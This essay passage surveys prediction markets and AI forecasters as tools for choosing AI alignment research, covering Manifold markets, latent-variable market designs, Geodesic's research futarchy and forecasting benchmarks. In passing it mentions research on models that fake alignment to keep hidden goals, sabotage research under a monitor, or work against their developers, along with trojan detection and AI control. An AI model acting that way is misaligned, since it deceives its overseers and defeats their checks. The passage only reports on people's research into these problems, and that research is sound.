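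Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* had a more careful resolution rule but still attracted few traders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studies "heuristic arguments", which are convincing without being strict proofs. ARC hopes they could show why a model makes a prediction. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because someone will be smiling, or because someone will tamper with the camera. The market lists five ways to resolve YES and two ways to resolve NO. A broadly usable method for detecting such differences would count as YES, and so would a public statement by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment. A method that worked on toy examples but missed backdoors in the language model Llama 2 would not count. The market reached 26%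 with five traders, who had bet M51 between them, or about 50 cents, which is too little for the price to mean much.

Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, came closest to Wentworth's request. On Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should...*, 22 traders bet on whether Pfau would think that the largest share of the field should focus on aligning AI systems that do AI research. Pfau sold an existing stake, promised not to trade again, and resolved the market NO on 21 January. Pfau explained that the problem was very important but probably could not absorb as many researchers as interpretability. Pfau gave the example of AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers. Pfau thought that if enough alignment researchers moved to control to outnumber those in interpretability, the loss to their current work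 would outweigh the gain. Pfau found the question very hard to resolve and thought NO fitted only marginally better. A researcher who saw only the NO might conclude that Pfau had lost interest in the problem.

LessWrong's own markets don't rely on one judge. Users vote each year on the best posts, and the site's Manifold account runs markets on whether individual posts will make the top fifty. These markets address almost exactly what Wentworth had wanted to know, which was what recent papers and posts he had overlooked that other people expected to value in hindsight. According to Manifold's *Markets by Less Wrong*, a post on AI control was at 95% when its market resolved, and a post on an alignment method called self-other overlap was at 11%.

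Most of these markets have fewer than 20 traders, but they resolve on a regular schedule, so a reader can check how accurate they have been. A rough price may also be good enough for the small decision they concern, whether to spend an hour reading something. But a vote rewards posts with wide appeal. One of the best-attended markets, with 39 traders, was about an essay on a defence lawyer's dishonest clients.

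Around the time of tailcalled's markets, Esben Kran of Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, announced Alignment Markets, a set also hosted on Manifold. People could bet on competitions in AI forecasting, in teaching models about moral uncertainty, and in detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a network. Competitions have clear results and finish soon, but a forecast of how well the winners will detect trojans only helps researchers choose what to work on if the competition resembles the problem they care about.

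### Markets on latent variables

tailcalled's next idea was to get a forecast of something vague without relying on a judge at all. On 10 December 2022 tailcalled, in *Will Manifold Markets/Metaculus have built-in support for reflective latent variables by 2025?*, proposed markets on latent variables. These are quantities that nobody can observe directly but that affect several things people can observe. Ageing is an example, with grey hair and muscle weakness among its indicators.

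The full proposal, *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023), uses the example of when AI will code better than people. Four markets might cover a benchmark, a programming competition, a declaration by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and a 50% fall in the number of software engineers. Suppose their average predicted dates are five years apart, with wide uncertainty around each. The events might happen in a fixed order at five-year intervals, or in almost any order. Separate prices don't show which is more likely. This matters because success on the benchmark would be a warning of what was coming in the first case, but would mean little in the second.

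A latent-variable market adds an unobserved quantity z and assumes that the indicators are independent once z is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(z) × P(x₁ | z) × … × P(xₙ | z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. This keeps the number of estimates manageable. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but if z has two values, traders need to supply only 21 probabilities.

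As an illustration, let z be whether a research programme is fruitful, and suppose the market gives this a 30% chance. There are three indicators, such as whether an AI company adopts one of the programme's methods, and each has an 80% chance of a YES if the programme is fruitful and a 20% chance if not. A trader raises the chance that the programme is fruitful to 50%. Once the indicators resolve, the trader's score is

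log(probability of the actual answers after the bet ÷ their probability before it).

The bet raised the probability of three YES answers from 0.159 to 0.26, so the trader gains 0.49 if all three answers are YES. It lowered the probability of three NO answers from 0.361 to 0.26, so the trader loses 0.33 if all three are NO. The trader has bet on whether the programme is fruitful without anyone ever having to decide whether it was.

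People can also bet on the indicators' quality. tailcalled's *Will Manifold Markets have built-in support for reflective latent variables by 2025?* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. If a leak showed that Russia was determined to keep Crimea whatever happened elsewhere, traders could record that control of Crimea had become a poor guide to who was winning. tailcalled recommended at least three indicators, and preferably many more, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to tell which is the better measure.

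This would remove the judge but not the need for good questions. The indicators define what the market measures, so if all of them track a programme's popularity, "fruitful" will just mean popular. The method would also be harder for traders to use. A sceptic doubted that it would beat a simple set of ordinary and conditional markets, arguing that most of the useful information would come from people betting directly on z. tailcalled answered that the aim was to score those bets fairly when z has no objective definition. Another reader admired the idea but expected complicated bets to put people off, since many dull questions already attracted few forecasters.

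tailcalled built a working demonstration, met Metaculus staff and, in *Latent variable prediction markets mockup + designer request*, offered up to $10,000 towards design and programming. Neither site added the feature by 2025. tailcalled later became less enthusiastic, partly because of the turn against Bayesianism, and now thinks people need a better way to trace outcomes to their root causes more than a better way to predict them.

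### What Metaculus published

Besides offering help with wording, a Metaculus representative told Wentworth in 2022 that the site was setting up an AI forecasting research programme. Part of the programme would involve predicting the resources going to different approaches to alignment and the impact of each. The representative asked alignment researchers how to make the results useful and offered Wentworth a call.

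The advertisement for the team, *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting*, described a broader job of organizing the site's AI analyses and producing forecasts on "an enormous set of questions concerning the trajectory of AI", for researchers, forecasters and decision makers.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, had already commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Javier Prieto checked the accuracy of the forecasts on them for the foundation in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Such a check is sensible before relying on forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they changed a grant.

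In December 2023 Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere and colleagues at the consultancy Arb Research published *AI safety forecasting questions*, which has a section on safety and alignment. This was the kind of systematic question writing that Wentworth had said was missing. The list also shows why such writing was difficult, since many entries were phrased as forecasting questions but had no practical way to be resolved, and others were really research projects. In another version, *Long list of AI questions*, the team recommended that Open Philanthropy use the questions for forecasting and research, and noted that fewer would suit Metaculus than Manifold because Metaculus has strict rules.

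Metaculus used the list for a series, *Future of AI*, which opened on 31 January 2024. Its subjects include new AI models, the European Union's AI Act and the safety teams at AI laboratories. A question about a laboratory's safety team could help a researcher decide where to apply for a job, but it doesn't compare the ideas the team might pursue. By spring 2024 the site had returned to the subject of capabilities with a series on how AI models would score on technical benchmarks, according to the EA Forum's *Metaculus* page.

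*Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament* says the questions in this later tournament were meant to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies AI governance. It also says that Metaculus' influenza forecasts had strengthened those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped train models of how the disease spreads. There is no known comparable account of an alignment researcher using Metaculus' forecasts to choose a project.

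## Markets that chose research projects, and AI forecasters, 2025 to 2026

In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), published at the end of September, the new AI safety startup Geodesic promised to run whichever research projects traders on Manifold rated highest. Unlike the markets described so far, these would decide what people worked on. This was a form of futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose the action that conditional markets predict will have the best result. As far as the company knew, nobody had publicly used futarchy to pick research projects before.

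### Nine proposals for three places

The projects were for MARS, a programme in which mentors help newcomers to alignment do a research project. Geodesic had drafted nine proposals in three groups, one for each mentor or pair of mentors, and would run one proposal from each group. One proposal was to find the best way to prompt a trusted model to catch another model sabotaging research. Another was to test whether language models can predict each other's abilities. These were options for the coming months, whereas tailcalled's markets had covered whole programmes over four years.

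For each proposal, traders bet on five outcomes:

- a LessWrong post within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- at least 150 upvotes for that post in the same month
- a paper on arXiv, the online archive where researchers post their work, within nine months
- acceptance of the paper by one of three leading machine-learning conferences within six months of its appearance
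- at least ten citations of the paper within a year of its appearance

The company would average the five prices for each proposal, run the proposal with the highest average in each group, and cancel all bets on the other six.

A trader called BoltonBailey noticed a problem with the averages. If a team produces no paper, the last two questions resolve N/A, so their prices already assume that a paper exists. BoltonBailey compared two imaginary projects:

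| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of conference acceptance, given a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of ten citations, given a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Sum of the three prices | 180 | 220 |
| Sum of the actual chances | 160 | 60 |

Project A's actual chance of getting into a conference is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 40% for citations, so its total is 80 + 40 + 40 = 160. Project B has a 20% chance of each outcome, for a total of 60. The rule would still choose B, which will probably produce nothing. It ranks projects by p + q + r, where p is the chance of a paper and q and r are the chances of the two later outcomes given a paper. It should rank them by p(1 + q + r). The rule therefore favours projects that seldom lead to a paper but do very well when they do.

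The organisers confirmed that B would win and agreed that using the actual chances probably made more sense. They had wanted a score that anyone could work out at a glance. They also thought such cases were unlikely, because a small team can fairly easily produce a paper in nine months, while getting ten citations is much harder. If every proposal has about the same chance of producing a paper, both formulas rank them in the same order.

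One of the three winners soon cast doubt on that assumption. "Goal crystallisation" was meant to find out what happens to a model's hidden goal when the model pretends to be aligned throughout training and developers keep rewarding it for complying. A member of the team later wrote, in *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, that the team could not reach a positive result and had to shut the project down. The other winners were a study of whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities and a study of whether models learn which tasks humans can oversee well and resist generalising beyond them. No known account describes what those two produced or how any of the markets resolved. Some markets may still be open, since a paper that appeared at the end of the nine months would have until at least July 2027 to collect citations.

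Even with a full set of results, it would be hard to tell whether the markets chose well, because nobody ran the six rejected projects and the mentors did not publish the choices they would have made without the markets.

### Upvotes and hindsight

The five outcomes need no judge, and all should be known within about two years, but they mostly measure how other people receive the work. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, Wentworth wanted to know what he would later wish he had paid attention to, or had moved on from sooner. The goal crystallisation team partly addresses the second question in its post-mortem, where it looks for the point at which it could have found a signal to stop. A clear account of a dead end could save other researchers months of work, but under Geodesic's rules it would count only through its upvotes. It could still satisfy the first outcome,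 which requires a popular post but not a positive result.

One reader worried that people would exploit LessWrong's upvotes. Jason Brown, an organiser who also mentored the goal crystallisation team, replied as JasonB that the teams gained nothing extra from a popular post. Brown thought there was little danger of selecting a weak idea because it would make a catchy post, since there were so few proposals, and that using several outcomes reduced the danger further. Brown accepted that if many people chose research this way, upvotes could become a harmful measure and better ones would be needed. An obvious candidate is a sixth market on whether the mentor would choose the same project again a year later. That market would again depend on a person's judgment, but a mentor who has supervised the project is better placed to answer than tailcalled was to assess four programmes.

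### What a conditional price leaves out

Even with better scoring, a conditional price need not show what difference choosing a project would make.

A mentor might have to choose between a hard project and an easy one without yet knowing whether their student will be strong or weak. A strong student has a 60% chance of success on the hard project and 80% on the easy one. For a weak student, the chances are 10% and 40%. The mentor plans to give a strong student the hard project and a weak student the easy one. Before the mentor finds out which kind of student it is, traders who know this plan will price the hard project at 60%, because it will go ahead only with a strong student, and the easy one at 40%. These prices would make the hard project look more likely to succeed, although either kind of student would have a better chance on the easy one.

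According to a comment on *quick proposal futarchy regrantor using manifund please*, a suggestion for choosing grants by futarchy, the difficulty arises when markets only advise. If the prices make the decision, the mentor cannot act on private knowledge of the student. Geodesic let the prices make the decision, and its mentors also traded, as Hanson recommends, so that their knowledge could enter the prices before the choice. When a reader asked whether the company would choose some projects at random, as the pseudonymous blogger dynomight had suggested, JasonB gave these two reasons for not doing so. Brown added that the options were all of a similar kind.

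Letting the prices decide doesn't entirely remove the problem, because news may arrive while people are still trading. A project might, for example, be due to report a pilot result the day before the market closes. If good and bad results are equally likely, and the project has a 70% chance of success after a good one and 10% after a bad one, its overall chance is 40%. Its rival has a steady 50% chance. Traders can still safely pay up to 70% for the project from the first day, because after a bad pilot the rival will be chosen and they will get their money back. Anyone who consults the earlier prices will therefore be misled, even if the final ones are right.

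Random choice avoids this because a coin toss gives no information about the student or the pilot. The price of a project that might be chosen by lottery therefore has to reflect its chance of success in all circumstances. But random choice also gives some places to projects that traders think are worse, and with only three places, giving up even one would have been a large loss.

### What real money paid for

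In 2022 one of Wentworth's readers wanted alignment markets with real money and high liquidity. By 2026 Kalshi and its rival Polymarket handled billions of dollars of bets a month. In a study for the magazine Asterisk (2026), Dan Schwarz found that sports accounted for about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80% on Polymarket.

The study covered about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. Schwarz first removed categories that never seemed useful, such as sports and entertainment, which left 13,500 markets. AI tools then sorted these by what a reader might gain from them, such as a warning of some risk or a check on a politician's claims, and Schwarz adjusted the criteria until the results looked right. That left 6,797 potentially useful markets. Trading in these markets peaked at $534 million a month around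 the 2024 election and has not grown since. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample.

A few dozen markets concerned AI, with $25 million of trading between them. Most were on which company would have the best model on a given date, sometimes later the same week, and Kalshi settled its weekly question by a public vote on the models' answers. Schwarz could not imagine anyone learning much from them about which supplier or regulation to choose. They are even less relevant to a researcher choosing a project than the timelines questions Wentworth complained about.

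Schwarz also looked for people who use the forecasts and found them mainly where markets track wars and similar risks, because journalists report those forecasts to shipping companies and energy traders. In other areas, markets were often accurate, but few people seemed to act on them. Metaculus, where Schwarz was once chief technology officer, had published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with little effect on institutions. Even its conditional questions had found few users. Schwarz concludes that the bottleneck is now getting forecasts to people, and expects chatbots to do this better than markets.

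Schwarz has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. The company's own tools also did the sorting. The sports figures hardly depend on this, but his conclusion about demand is more open to doubt. It rests largely on his not having seen organisations use the forecasts, and a researcher could change plans after reading a price without anyone else knowing.

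### Forecasts for a few dollars

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process and runs more copies to research parts of the question. Scott Alexander's July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which he asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system returned 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

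In the same month, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI forecasters had probably matched skilled humans on its ForecastBench test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. By 20 August, AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer tournament, including first. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now matched or beat the best humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose chatbots about six months behind.

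AI forecasters remove some of the practical obstacles from 2022. At $8 each, forecasts on Wentworth's four narrower questions for all four programmes would cost $128 and need neither traders nor a subsidy. Alexander also expects cheap AI traders to make prediction markets more accurate, with hundreds of agents betting on each question. Those traders would still need a reason to bet. In the earlier example of a M1,000 bet on natural abstractions, the expected profit was less than $2, so an AI trader that first spent $8 on research would lose money.

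Alexander lists three kinds of question on which the new forecasters are less reliable, and a researcher choosing projects needs all three.

The first is conditional questions, on which the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question is. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. A better test was some months away.

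AI forecasters can help answer causal questions with a method that would be too much work for people. In the mentor example, one could ask for four forecasts, one for each project with each kind of student, and then compare the projects for the same kind of student. The easy project leads by 20 points for a strong student and 30 for a weak one. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of forecasts, but an AI system can make them all for somewhat more money. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right factors, and if nobody includes the student's ability, the comparison goes wrong in the same way the market's did.

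The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision causes. They can't do this with a research career, so good results in the game would be only indirect evidence.

The third weakness is in forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters put a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress for years, though a single miss like this could be chance. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress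 most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

This matters even for questions that don't mention AI progress. Wentworth wanted to know whether someone else would prove his conjecture if he left it alone. By late 2026 an AI system could well be the one to prove it, so the forecast depends on how quickly AI systems improve at mathematics.

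Readers may also decide that a forecast is beyond the systems' competence just when they dislike it. Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander's allies were putting much of their money and effort into this cause. FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they challenged a cherished view.

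### Whether AI can recognise good research

Wentworth's main questions were about which work he or someone he trusts would come to value. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested AI models on a similar question in *TASTE*, giving them 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance, and a third scored lower.

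With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the best model's advantage over guessing is uncertain and the below-chance score may be bad luck. Still, these results show no sign of the rapid improvement that models made on ordinary forecasting questions over the same period.

Predicting what one named researcher will think may be easier than predicting a panel's judgment. A forecaster can read everything that person has written, and a careful trader could have found tailcalled's doubts about Bayesianism that way. But the labels in *TASTE* were also experts' opinions, and the models predicted them poorly. Someone who pays $8 for an estimate of the chance that Wentworth will admire a paper in 2029 will get a precise number without much evidence that it is reliable.

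### Questions that never resolve

Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, proposes prediction markets that don't need a verdict on the question. Klett's example is whether AI models seek reward or have come to seek whatever helps them survive training. No single event will settle this, and Klett doubts that scientists in such a young field could organise a trustworthy consensus.

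The design has two kinds of market. In one, people trade an idea, such as "language models generalise beyond their training data", through a contract that never expires or pays out. In the other, they bet on the results of individual experiments. A scientist who sets up a market on an experiment may bet on it with inside knowledge of the result, but must take the profits as options on the idea, in a direction fixed beforehand. If the experiment supports the idea, the scientist receives calls, which give the right to buy the contract at a set price and gain value when it rises. If the experiment goes against the idea, the scientist receives puts, which gain value when the contract falls.

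The dealers who sell these options protect themselves by trading the contract in the same direction. Each supportive experiment therefore creates demand for the contract, and traders who expect more such experiments will buy it in advance. Klett argues that the price will reflect the expected direction of future evidence. Scientists also have a reason to work carefully, since their options will lose value if later experiments point the other way.

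A price of this kind would address Wentworth's question about future evidence on the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it probably would not stay tied to that evidence. In existing markets for contracts without an expiry date, regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the price close to that of a real asset, such as bitcoin. An idea has no such outside price, so traders would buy because they expected others to buy, and enthusiasm alone could keep the price high for years.

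The scientist also decides what counts as support. Believers could run many easy experiments that their idea was bound to pass, and each would create more demand. Klett's safeguard works only if later, better experiments contradict the easy ones, which may not happen if believers run most of the experiments.

It is also hard to find anyone to bet against a scientist who knows the answer. Klett replies that if an experiment matters to the price of the idea, traders will want to predict its result, and the money they leave in the market will pay the scientist. But this requires an already active market in the idea, and even ordinary markets on research programmes attracted only 20 or 30 traders. The only commenter, Julian Bradshaw, suggested that AI forecasters could supply the liquidity and read the many new papers, while humans pointed out valuable experiments that the AI systems overlooked.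 That might solve the shortage of traders, but the results on *TASTE* suggest that humans would have many such experiments to point out.

### What a grantmaker wants to know

Wentworth had also advised question writers to imagine being a grantmaker. For a strategy summit in October 2026, Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, listed questions a grantmaker might want answered, then collected comments from about five people. The first question in his list, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would, if anything, be higher. Another said that AI systems were now superhuman at forecasting, so one could just ask them.

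This is an ordinary forecasting question that will have a clear answer in two years, and could affect real decisions. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. A funder whose wealth is all in such shares has an expected loss of 8% if the chance of a crash is 10%, and 16% if the chance is 20%.

The funder can't decide whether to sell from the forecast alone. Chen also asks how exposed the field's funding is, and one commenter suggested that a crash might matter less because money would be worth less afterward. If AI progress had stalled, there might be less urgent work to pay for. But a funder who had sold in time could be one of the few still able to pay researchers' salaries, and each dollar would then do more good than before.
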